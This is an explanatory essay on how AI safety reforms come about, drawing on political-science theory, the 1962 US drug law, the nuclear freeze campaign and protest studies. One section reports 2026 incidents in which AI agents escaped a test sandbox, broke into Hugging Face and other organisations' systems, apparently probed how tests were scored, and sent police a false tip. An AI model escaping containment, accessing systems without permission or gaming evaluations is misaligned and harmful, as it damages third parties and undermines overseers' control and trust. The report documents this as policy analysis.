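# How AI safety reforms come about: collective campaigns, individual actors and institutional change

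## What counts as a safety reform, and how its causes can be judged

An AI safety reform is a change in law, company rules, organisation or practice that is meant to reduce harm from AI systems. The harm may come from people who misuse a system, for instance to break into computer networks, or from a system that acts in ways its makers did not intend. Reforms include statutes, policies that companies write for themselves, and promises that companies make to governments. Most of those now in force date from after 2022. A weak or misguided rule still counts as a reform if it is meant to reduce harm. Marches, open letters and resignations are not themselves reforms, though they may be among the causes of one.

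Nearly all of these reforms concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Training such a model takes more chips, electricity and specialist staff than most companies can afford. The best-known frontier developers in the United States are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; Meta; and xAI. Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities a company regards as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic worked on the text with METR, an organisation that tests AI models. By December 2025 twelve companies had published such policies, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), and lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York had drawn on them for binding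 rules.

### Adopted, carried out, lasting

A reform is adopted when the people with authority over the matter agree to it, as when a legislature passes a bill or a company publishes a policy. An adopted reform may still not be carried out, which can require, for example, that a regulator hire inspectors or that a developer run the promised tests before a release. A reform lasts if it survives pressure to drop it, such as when a rival is about to release a stronger model or a new government dislikes the rule.

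Anthropic's framework contained a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the framework in February 2026, and *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had adopted the pledge, but it did not last. The framework is still in force, so it makes sense to apply the tests to each promise rather than to a document as a whole.

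The same thing happens to laws. In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied why some American reforms of taxes, farm subsidies, airlines and government procurement lasted after they passed, while politicians quietly reversed or eroded others. He argues that the lasting reforms broke up the existing group of interests around a policy and changed the politics of the field. On that view, a safety rule is at risk from the start if it leaves every company, regulator and legislator with the same incentives as before.

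*The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010), a review of research by sociologists, divides lawmaking into agenda setting, the content of the bill, its passage and its implementation. Protest has the most influence on agenda setting. A movement can therefore be the reason legislators took up a subject without influencing what they wrote, and people who disagree about whether it "caused the law" may be talking about different stages.

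### Crowds, persons and rules

Reform can be explained in three ways: by many people acting together, by particular individuals, or by the rules and organisations that determine who may act.

The leading theory of collective action, political opportunity, holds that a movement's success depends heavily on conditions outside the movement, above all on whether elites are divided and whether allies hold office. The idea goes back to Peter Eisinger's 1973 study of riots in American cities. *Conceptualizing Political Opportunity* (Meyer and Minkoff, 2004) recounts his finding that some city governments headed off protest by inviting people to raise grievances through ordinary channels, while authorities in cities with no visible opening repressed or discouraged dissent until no protest emerged. Sidney Tarrow later divided "openness" into a list of factors, which Hanspeter Kriesi, another scholar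 of protest, gives as access to the political system, the stability of political alignments, the availability of allies and, in a later version, conflict within and among elites. When leaders disagree, one faction benefits from a movement's support, and an ally in office can then call a hearing or offer an amendment, which the movement cannot do itself.

Amenta and colleagues give this some support. They collected 45 journal articles from 2001 to 2009, covering 54 movements or movement organisations, and found at least one positive effect on politics in 50 of the 54 cases. In 47 of those 50, the effect depended on other circumstances, such as a favourable political alignment. The sample overstates movements' influence, though, because researchers prefer to study big ones. Of the 24 analyses of labour, black civil rights and feminism, 3 found weak influence or none, compared with 13 of the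 30 analyses of other movements, counting one that found negative influence.

Critics of the theory complain that it explains too much. Meyer and Minkoff repeat an earlier warning that the concept could become a "sponge" for every feature of a movement's surroundings, and note that scholars have built it from anywhere between one and five components. They also argue that the conditions that produce large protests may differ from those that change policy. American campaigners against nuclear weapons reached their widest audiences when government policy looked most hostile, which is when they were least likely to get what they wanted. A large protest is therefore poor evidence of influence, and may even be a sign that ordinary routes to influence have closed.

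Theories about individuals centre on the policy entrepreneur, a person who carries a proposal from one opportunity to the next until it can pass. The term belongs to a wider account that the political scientist John Kingdon set out in 1984 in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as a theory of policymaking under ambiguity, when people can think about the same problem in more than one way. Kingdon pictured three streams that flow through a political system at the same time:

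- The problem stream is the process by which people come to see some condition as a problem that government ought to solve. An accident can do this, and so can complaints about an existing programme.
- The policy stream consists of proposals. Analysts, academics and officials draft and compare them, often for years, whether or not anybody in power is interested.
- The politics stream is made up of elections, changes of public mood and the work of interest groups.

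Each stream has its own timing. A policy window is the short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, so that a law can pass. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention tends to shift abruptly to another problem before anyone can develop a solution from scratch, so the solution may have to exist before the problem becomes urgent. Most windows close unused. The policy entrepreneur's job is to keep a draft ready, present it as the answer to whatever has alarmed people, and find a politician with a reason to adopt it.

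*From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026), a Brookings Institution review of this literature, lists some of the methods policy entrepreneurs use. They break a large reform into small steps so that decision-makers commit to each step before the reform's full scope is visible. They also go "venue shopping", taking a proposal that has failed in one forum to a friendlier one, as an advocate might go from Congress to a state legislature. Signé also describes a later refinement that separates the window for getting on the agenda from the window for a decision. Widely discussed proposals can still fail in the second window, where vetoes and party numbers matter.

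Two of the studies in Signé's review deal with AI. Schiff (2024) compared attention to AI on social media and in the US Congress, and found that the public led politicians on AI's economic side but not on its ethics, even though politicians were themselves paying more attention to ethics. Khanal and colleagues (2025) call the big technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they work in all three streams at once: they promote some problems over others, offer their own platforms as the solution, and pay for lobbying and research. So the most effective entrepreneur in a dispute over a reform may well be working against it.

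Kingdon's account is too flexible, because anyone who already knows that a law passed can look back and find a policy window. Cairney (2017) complains in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that most scholars apply it superficially, without connecting its concepts to their results. The account is more useful as a warning to write the draft early than as proof that a particular person was indispensable.

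Institutional explanations begin with the rules. *Institutions in the politics of policy change* goes through Kingdon's account and shows how formal and informal rules shape the politics at each point. The best-known institutional theory comes from Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who in 1993 described "policy monopolies", stable arrangements in which the same people control both how everyone defines an issue and who gets to decide it. Policy can then stay the same for decades and change quickly once new actors gain access to the decision. This helps explain why similar accidents produce a law in one country and nothing in another. It is less good at explaining timing, since rules unchanged for twenty years cannot by themselves explain why a reform came in a particular month.

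Rules also shape what people can do inside a company. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between exit, which means leaving an organisation one objects to, and voice, which means staying and trying to change it. In his view, exit usually requires no sacrifice unless loyalty holds a person back, while voice takes time, effort and sometimes money. He also argued that departures signal dissatisfaction and may push an organisation to change its ways.

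Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, applied the distinction between voice and exit to AI researchers, whose bargaining power he traced to a shortage of talent. When staff are hard to replace, their objections can be effective because their employer has reason to fear that they will leave. He counted the 2018 protest at Google among their successes. It preceded the company's published AI principles, which included a pledge on weapons. But once objectors leave, fewer people remain inside the company to object.

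### Testing a claimed cause

Campaigners, legislators and companies all have reasons to claim credit for a reform or to deny it to others. European Civic Forum's *ECA 2022 Discussion Paper* (2023) adds that the causes of a campaign's success are often so closely related that nobody can separate cause from effect. Meyer and Minkoff point out that the conditions that give rise to a protest may also give rise to the policy change, so an analyst who traces the two together can easily give the protest either no credit or all of it.

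One remedy is process tracing, which follows documents and dates from the action to the decision. The investigator writes down the rival explanations, works out what evidence each would leave if true, and looks for it in minutes, letters, drafts and interviews. Some evidence can only rule an explanation out. For example, dates can show that a decision came before the campaign and so was not caused by it, but the right order of dates does not prove that the campaign was the cause. A private memo in which an official gives the campaign as the reason for giving way can come close to settling the matter. The aim is to recover the steps between the action and the decision. Felix Kolb makes the case for such causal mechanisms in *Protest and Opportunities*, against "black-box" theories that connect a movement to an outcome without explaining how one led to the other.

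The timing of a decision can help show whether a campaign caused it, but does not settle the question. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023), an essay on whether protest has ever restrained a technology, describes two cancelled geoengineering experiments related to cooling the Earth by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Harvard researchers had planned a trial flight in northern Sweden, without releasing any particles, when the Saami Council and Swedish environmental groups published a letter demanding cancellation. About a month later, the project's advisory committee put the flight on hold. The British SPICE team also cancelled its experiment after a letter against it, eventually signed by more than fifty organisations. But the team had postponed the experiment earlier on the day the letter appeared, partly because it expected opposition from such groups. It also had a conflict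 of interest over a patent application, which the lead scientist later gave as his reason for cancelling. Harrison gives public pressure much more credit in the Swedish case than in the British one.

Harrison expresses that credit as a counterfactual effect, which is the probability of a reform with a given action minus its probability without that action. The first probability need not be 100% just because the reform happened, since an event can occur without having been certain. Harrison's definition originally used 100%, until a reader raised this objection. If protest raised the chance of a law from 40% to 60%, its effect is 20 percentage points, even after the law has passed.

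Harrison's estimates for past protests, in percentage points, are these:

| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest |
|---|---|
| Specific UK emissions reductions, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of the Harvard geoengineering flight | 30–60 |
| Europe's de facto moratorium on genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of the SPICE experiment | 10–30 |
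| Germany's phase-out of nuclear power, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs (gases that damage the ozone layer), late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Nuclear treaties that followed Reagan's shift | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons, early 1990s | 5–15 |
| Sweden giving up its nuclear weapons programme, late 1960s | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs, from 1990 | 1–10 |

These estimates are Harrison's own judgements, and the ranges express his uncertainty rather than the result of a statistical procedure. He spent a few hours on each case, says he may have missed important history, and discloses that he has taken part in AI protests. He also looked specifically for technologies that societies had restrained, so the table cannot show how often protest fails. David Meyer, who has studied the movements against nuclear weapons for decades, is more guarded about their effect. He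 says their efforts "worked, sometimes, somewhat, for a while", and that the protesters got much less than they had asked for. The ordering in the table is still informative. Harrison gives protest more credit for Reagan's change of course than for the later treaties, and more for the first national bans on CFCs than for the later international rules. This is roughly what one would expect if other people's decisions dilute a protest's effect at each further step.

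Even perfect estimates would not settle every argument about credit. Suppose, for example, that a safety law can pass only if there is an accident, a bill is ready and a majority is willing to vote for it. If these conditions are independent and have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the law passes with probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10.

If any one of the three conditions is missing, the probability of reform falls to zero. The journalists who publicised the accident, the people who drafted the bill and the organisers who won the majority can therefore each correctly say that the whole effect depended on them. Their shares add up to 300% because, when several causes are each necessary, credit does not divide into portions that sum to 100%. The question of which one caused the reform therefore has no single answer.

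A cause is better judged by how much a bit more effort would have changed the chance of reform. Suppose a law needs an accident, a ready bill and a majority, with independent chances of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, so that its overall chance is 0.10. If the drafters double the chance that a bill is ready, to 0.8, the law's chance doubles to 0.20. The size of that gain depends on everyone else's work. If a majority were only one-tenth as likely, the same drafting effort would raise the law's chance from 0.01 to 0.02. In practice, the conditions also affect each other. If the chance of a majority is 0.8 after an accident and 0.2 without one, it still averages 0.5, but the law's chance with the original drafting effort rises to 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16. Part of what looks like the organisers' success in winning a majority is then due to the accident.

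The opposite puzzle arises when two causes would each have been enough. In the 1980s Friends of the Earth urged British shoppers to boycott products containing CFCs, and the country's aerosol industry dropped its opposition to regulation. Around the same time the American manufacturer DuPont saw that it could profit from selling substitutes, and Harrison is unsure how much such calculations, rather than the boycott, influenced the firms. If either the boycott or the profit motive would have sufficed, removing just one would have changed nothing, so each has a counterfactual effect of zero.

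## How accidents lead to new rules

A focusing event is a sudden, visible accident or scandal that puts a problem on the public agenda. The process starts with harm or a near miss that somebody discloses. The press and the public take notice, and officials look for a response. They tend to take up a proposal that already exists, and they have to decide on it before attention fades.

The political scientist Thomas Birkland has studied why some of these events change policy and others do not. He defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and rare, causes harm or suggests worse harm to come, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at about the same time. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most changed which issues dominated debate in their field. He also found that interest groups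 often tried to widen the issue or contain it. After an oil spill, for instance, environmentalists may blame weak laws while the shipping company blames one captain.

Whether an accident leads to new rules depends partly on who is already organised. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. An established community of scientists and engineers wants stricter building standards and can press for them after each earthquake. For a long time there was no comparable group for hurricanes, and Congress talked mostly about relief for the victims. Congress had argued over liability for oil spills since the 1970s without passing a comprehensive law. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and the Oil Pollution Act followed in August 1990.

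### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

The American drug law of 1962 is a well-known example of a law that followed an accident. Hamburg, in *Celebrating a Public Health Milestone*, described it as Congress's response to the birth of thousands of malformed children, mostly in Europe, whose mothers had taken the drug thalidomide. She was then head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. But according to a longer account by the agency's historian, John Swann, in FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, much of the law existed before Americans had heard of thalidomide.

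Swann first describes an earlier accident, which began in October 1937 when a company started selling the anti-infective drug sulfanilamide in a solvent related to antifreeze. The 1906 law required no testing before sale, and the company had checked things like taste and colour. Reports of deaths arrived within days. Bills to strengthen the law had been making little progress in Congress, although the FDA wanted them and Franklin Roosevelt's government was receptive. After the deaths, Congress took the bills seriously, and in 1938 Roosevelt signed an act that required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before they sold it. The act did not explicitly require that a drug work, and it let an application take effect automatically if the FDA failed to act within 60 days.

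Senator Estes Kefauver, a Democrat from Tennessee, opened hearings on the drug industry in 1959 because he objected to high prices. A former company executive complained to the senators about misleading advertising, then remarked that some of the products did not even work. The remark attracted much attention. Kefauver's 1961 bill combined measures on prices with tighter FDA control over drug trials. The industry, the American Medical Association, many medical researchers and some Democrats opposed it, and the White House did not support it.

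Thalidomide was a sedative, on sale in Germany since 1956, that doctors also gave for morning sickness. The application to sell it in the United States reached the FDA in September 1960 and went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had joined the agency about a month earlier. She thought the evidence read more like testimonials than clinical research, and returned the application as incomplete before the 60-day review period ended. The company kept pressing her and went to her superior, but he and her colleagues backed her. In early 1961 she read a report in a British medical journal of nerve damage in patients taking the drug. During the Second World War she had studied how drugs cross the placenta, so she asked for proof that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy.

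In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia independently linked thalidomide to clusters of severe birth defects, and it came off the German market at once. The company seeking to sell it in the United States withdrew its application the following March. In April 1962 Helen Taussig, a children's heart specialist who had seen affected babies in Europe, described them to Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, and then to Congress. The *New York Times* and the Associated Press ran a couple of reports, but no further coverage followed, and so far there had been almost no political response.

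Kefauver's bill still lacked enough support, and his staff knew about Kelsey's refusal. They leaked the story to the *Washington Post*, which put it on the front page in July. Newspapers across the country and abroad then covered it. In August President Kennedy warned Americans that thalidomide might still be in their medicine cabinets. The company had supplied it to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called an investigation, and the doctors had given it to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients, including more than 600 pregnant women. About 17 American babies were born with the drug's characteristic limb defects, roughly ten of them because of that investigation. Kennedy signed the law on 10 October, less than three months after the *Post* article.

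The thalidomide accident mainly added votes for the new law. The law's most important provision, which required manufacturers to prove that a drug was effective, came out of the hearings on prices and advertising. It would not have stopped thalidomide, which seemed to work well as a sedative. Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the market with the safety rule of 1938. The provisions on trials were more relevant to the accident. They gave the FDA closer supervision of trials and required patients' informed consent, but Kefauver had proposed stronger controls a year earlier.

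The bill also lost much of its original purpose. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, records that most of the provisions meant to increase price competition had gone by the time the bill passed. Public alarm over deformed babies helped Kefauver with safety and effectiveness, but not with the price controls that had started his investigation, because they were unrelated to the birth defects.

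Some critics think Congress acted too hastily. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the amendments "knee-jerk legislation" and argues that they entrenched animal testing, which would have missed the danger because thalidomide does not cause birth defects when given to pregnant rats and mice. The charge of haste is unfair, since the law followed three years of hearings. But it could still have rested on poor science, and a frightened public gives legislators little time to check.

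In Britain, where thalidomide had been on general sale, reform took much longer. *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* reports that officials were already debating drug regulation in private and that the tragedy made the debate public. Parliament did not pass the Medicines Act until 1968, and it took effect in 1971. The Act covered only new drugs, and the review of older ones ended in 1990. The amount of harm therefore cannot explain the speed of reform. A better explanation for the faster American reform is that the bill was already before Congress and its sponsor was looking for a way to pass it.

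### The AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. The agents escaped the isolated test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. METR, which assessed the incident, found that about 700 of more than 1,200 agents took part, apparently to understand how the test was scored.

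Other disclosures followed. Liu's *谷歌首席科学家警告：AI智能体攻击事件是“早期预警信号”* (2026) says that Anthropic searched its own evaluation records and reported in July that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations without permission. In October it disclosed that a model under evaluation had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, whose spam filter caught it. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that models from both companies had targeted government websites.

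These are the main actions that companies and governments took in the months after the first break-in:

| Date in 2026 | Action | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Two House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | In committee |
| August | OpenAI pauses part of its frontier training | Ended; its largest planned run restarted on 28 August |
| August | Anthropic halts outside cybersecurity evaluations and pauses its riskier training environments | Temporary, for several weeks |
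| 9 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into OpenAI | Senate hearing on rogue agents on 30 September; no law |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Ended on 1 October |
| 21 September | News of the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan House bill | Not law |
| 30 September | An investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) becomes public | Subpoenas and demands for testimony followed in October |
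| 15 October | News that the EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information | An inquiry under an existing law |
| 10 November | Two House members introduce the American AI Security Act | In committee |

The pauses were all temporary. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also moved resources towards safety in August. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) puts the main pause at two weeks. OpenAI paused again in September, for 11 days, because another model had gained limited access to the internet, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic described its own measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

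The second pause did change company practice, and the change had at least outlasted the pause. Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences, repaired the weaknesses they found, and barred internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). But METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system that same October and said they had not verified the company's fixes.

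Hawley, a Missouri Republican, used the hearing on 30 September to promote a bill that would make technology companies liable for attacks by their agents. This put him at odds with much of his party and with the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, may have had other reasons to begin its investigation. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* says only that the investigation began in the summer, but Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that it was under way before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. If so, the disclosure cannot have prompted it, although the subpoenas asked for documents on safety incidents. By late October the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Asianet Newsable's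 *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*.

As in 1962, much of what Congress considered had begun earlier. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) traces another House bill on frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act, to a draft from June. Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor introduced the Kill Switch Act only two days after OpenAI's disclosure, which suggests they had already been working on it. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. President Trump had signed an order on AI security on 2 June, but it set up only voluntary government testing. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the American AI Security Act would make such reviews compulsory, with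 the National Security Agency examining covered models before release.

None of these bills had become law by early December. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into final legislation. Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies had signed a voluntary accord in September.

### Does serious regulation wait for an accident?

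People who expect AI regulation to follow a visible accident often speak of a "warning shot", a small disaster that alerts everyone before a large one. In 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, used the phrase for that year's hacking incidents (The Indian Express, *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’*). He thought they had been minor only because the AI systems were not yet very powerful.

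The drug laws of 1938 and 1962 support the thesis, as do some events of 2026. At the same conference as Hassabis, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the industry had to get over its "allergy" to regulation. OpenAI asked Congress in September for mandatory national requirements, including independent assessments, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. In July, employees of several AI companies had petitioned for a slowdown. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

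But new rules do not require an accident. The European Union, California and New York had all adopted rules for frontier AI by the end of 2025, before any of these incidents. After the incidents, the EU's AI Office could question OpenAI and Anthropic in October because it already had a law to apply, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The thesis that accidents are necessary fits Congress better. AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that even narrow attempts to regulate technology have failed there over the years.

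A shocking event is not enough to produce new rules. In December 2012 a gunman killed twenty children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Four months later a proposal to extend background checks on gun buyers won a majority in the Senate but not the 60 votes it needed. Cases like this are easy to overlook when the examples are all laws that passed.

The president came to support the bill in 1962, whereas in 2026 Trump continued to resist calls to slow AI development and encouraged companies to police themselves. The harm in 2026 was also easier to dismiss. Americans in 1962 could see what Kelsey had prevented from the children born in Europe. The break-in at Hugging Face exposed a limited amount of private data, and people can take it as evidence either that testing finds problems before release or that companies cannot contain their own models.

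Public attention had not obviously faded by December. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites a November exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Neither figure isolates the effect of the July break-in, because further incidents, an election campaign and local disputes over data centres also kept AI in the news. The new Congress will have Democratic majorities in both houses, but the shape of its AI policy is still unclear, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

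Another difficulty with waiting for a warning shot is that the companies often decide who learns of it. Doctors in many countries could see thalidomide's effects for themselves, but when an AI agent misbehaves inside a company, the records belong to that company. Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, reported it before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely source. But Anthropic's three break-ins became public because Anthropic searched its records and published what it found.

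Outside reviewers depended on OpenAI's cooperation too. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at the company. They looked mainly at one week in July, although related activity had begun in May, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). They did not determine when OpenAI first knew. Hawley complained that the reviewers could not question the model behind most of the attack, and that OpenAI had redacted important details about it. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

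Congress could reduce that discretion by making incident reports mandatory, which AP lists among the leading proposals. The effect would depend heavily on how the law defined an incident. The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report one, but Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill covers only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means staging attacks on one's own systems) and only systems offered to third parties. The Hugging Face break-in began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so OpenAI might not have had to report it.

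## What mass protest can change: the nuclear freeze and measured effects

An accident gives legislators a reason to act, but they may only hold a hearing unless people they depend on want more. Mass protest is one way to press them. It can change opinion, because voters may learn of a problem from a march or its news coverage and come to agree with the marchers. It also gives politicians information. Members of Congress can learn from a poll how many constituents favour a measure, but not how many care enough to base their vote on it. Marching takes time and effort, so a large turnout suggests that many do. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann built formal models of this kind of signal in the 1990s.

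A rally can also change the people who attend it. Strangers meet and form local groups, which go on to raise money, lobby and canvass. A movement's more extreme members may make its moderates look reasonable, so that a politician who would never agree to a ban agrees to inspections. But the extremists can discredit the whole movement instead. Both the help and the harm to moderates are called the radical flank effect.

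### The nuclear freeze campaign

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student at MIT, published a four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". It proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them. Forsberg thought most people avoided campaigns against single weapons because such campaigns involved technical arguments and asked one side to give something up. She expected a simple freeze on both sides to win overwhelming support. Lovely recounts her reasoning in *Freeze AI!* (2026), an article that recommends the freeze as a model for opponents of the AI industry.

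The campaign started with local votes. Randy Kehler, who had resisted the Vietnam draft, and other activists put the freeze on the ballot in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts in 1980. It won 59% of the vote in districts that Ronald Reagan carried. In March 1982 more than 150 Vermont town meetings endorsed it. By the end of that year ten states had voted on the freeze, and all but Arizona had passed it. According to Lovely, the ballots covered about a third of the American electorate.

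Reagan's administration unintentionally helped the campaign. One defence official said that the country could fully recover from an all-out nuclear war in two to four years, and that everybody would survive if there were enough shovels. The campaign's coalition came to include pacifists, retired admirals, labour unions, people who wanted a balanced budget and, above all, religious groups. On 12 June 1982 an estimated one million people marched to Central Park in New York, in what was then the largest protest in American history.

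The House of Representatives rejected the freeze that August, by 204 votes to 202. Democrats gained seats in the November elections, and on 4 May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149. But members had amended it so that the freeze would lapse if the two countries failed to agree on reductions within a set time. Later that month the House voted 239 to 186 to fund the MX, a new long-range missile that a freeze would have prohibited. The Senate rejected the freeze in October, by 58 to 40.

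Reagan's language changed unevenly. In April 1982 he said in a radio address that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. In March 1983 he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in a speech while urging evangelical Christians to oppose the freeze. By January 1984 he was talking on television about the two countries' common interests. That November he won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who had endorsed the freeze.

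The United States and the Soviet Union never adopted the freeze. In December 1987, however, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader since 1985, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which abolished both countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two governments had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2019.

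### The dispute over the freeze's effect

In *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), the historian Lawrence Wittner argues that protesters in America and Europe did much to push an administration hostile to arms control into negotiating. Some of his evidence comes from officials. Robert McFarlane, who became Reagan's national security adviser in 1983, recalled that the White House had seen the freeze as a threat to funding for new weapons and to Reagan's re-election. George Shultz, the secretary of state, wrote in his memoirs that in October 1983 Reagan had talked of going to the Soviet leader, if arms control remained an issue, to propose abolishing nuclear weapons.

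The columnist Charles Krauthammer called the freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Rothman's *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* (2026) revived the phrase in December, when the anti-AI group Irreplaceable was modelling itself on the freeze. Critics of the freeze point out that in 1982 the Soviet Union already had new medium-range missiles aimed at Western Europe, while NATO had not yet deployed its own in response. They argue that stopping then would have preserved the imbalance and removed the Soviet government's reason to bargain, and that NATO gained something to trade by deploying its missiles from November 1983, despite huge protests. Others credit the eventual treaty on these missiles to Gorbachev, who wanted to reduce military spending and in February 1987 dropped his demand that it also limit Reagan's planned missile defences.

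Much of this criticism is about whether the freeze was good policy, a separate question from whether the campaign had influence. A president may worry about losing votes over a proposal even if it makes no strategic sense.

In November 1981, Reagan offered to cancel NATO's missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own, which became the central bargain of the 1987 treaty. The American movement's march in New York came seven months later, so it cannot have prompted the offer. European protest may have played a part, since hundreds of thousands of people had demonstrated in Bonn a month before the offer.

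Memoirs, interviews and official papers can show that the White House feared the freeze and when it changed its language, but not what Reagan would have done without the movement. He had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and he had other reasons to be alarmed in late 1983, when tensions with Moscow were high. The treaty is even harder to explain because it also depended on Gorbachev, and Harrison estimates that protest had less influence on it.

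The best-supported conclusion is that the freeze made it politically damaging for Reagan to look uninterested in arms control. Some of that pressure came through Congress. In 1983 a group of Democrats including Les Aspin and Al Gore supported the MX missile in return for a more flexible American negotiating position. They could bargain because the administration needed their votes and the freeze had made their own voters care about arms control.

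### Measuring a rally's effect with rain

Nobody can observe what would have happened in America without the nuclear freeze campaign. Local rallies are easier to study because researchers can compare towns, but a town with a large rally probably agreed with the protesters already. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) uses the weather to get around this problem.

The researchers studied the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending. On 15 April 2009, the deadline for filing tax returns, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended its rallies across the United States. At least a tenth of an inch of rain fell that day in 588 of the 2,758 counties in the study. Once the researchers had accounted for how often each county normally had rain in April, the rain that day was a matter of chance. They also adjusted for differences in population,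 income, race, unemployment and past votes. Before the rallies, the rainy and dry counties had voted similarly.

These were the differences between places that stayed dry and places where it rained:

| Outcome | Difference where it stayed dry |
|---|---|
| Attendance in 2009 | Higher by 0.082% of the population, about half the average turnout |
| Local Tea Party organisers, 2010 | About 13% more |
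| Donations to a Tea Party fund, 2010 | About 14% more |
| Strong support for the Tea Party, October 2010 | About 6 percentage points higher |
| Republican votes for the House, 2010 | Higher by 1.04% of the population, or about 7% more votes |
| Representatives' conservative voting score, 2010 | 3–4 points higher on a 100-point scale |

Good weather raised attendance by 0.082% of the population and Republican votes by 1.04%. Dividing the second figure by the first gives roughly 12 or 13 extra Republican votes for each extra protester, though the standard error implies a range of about 4 to 21. The change in representatives' scores amounted to about one more conservative vote out of the 24 the rating counted in 2010.

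The results count against the idea that protest works only as a signal to politicians. Rain does not change what people in a district believe, so politicians should learn nothing about voters from a rally that was small because of the weather. If they did misread the turnout, the effect should have faded as better information arrived, but the gap in representatives' voting did not shrink between 2009 and 2010. Madestam and colleagues think personal contact is a better explanation: people met at the rallies, set up local groups and recruited their neighbours.

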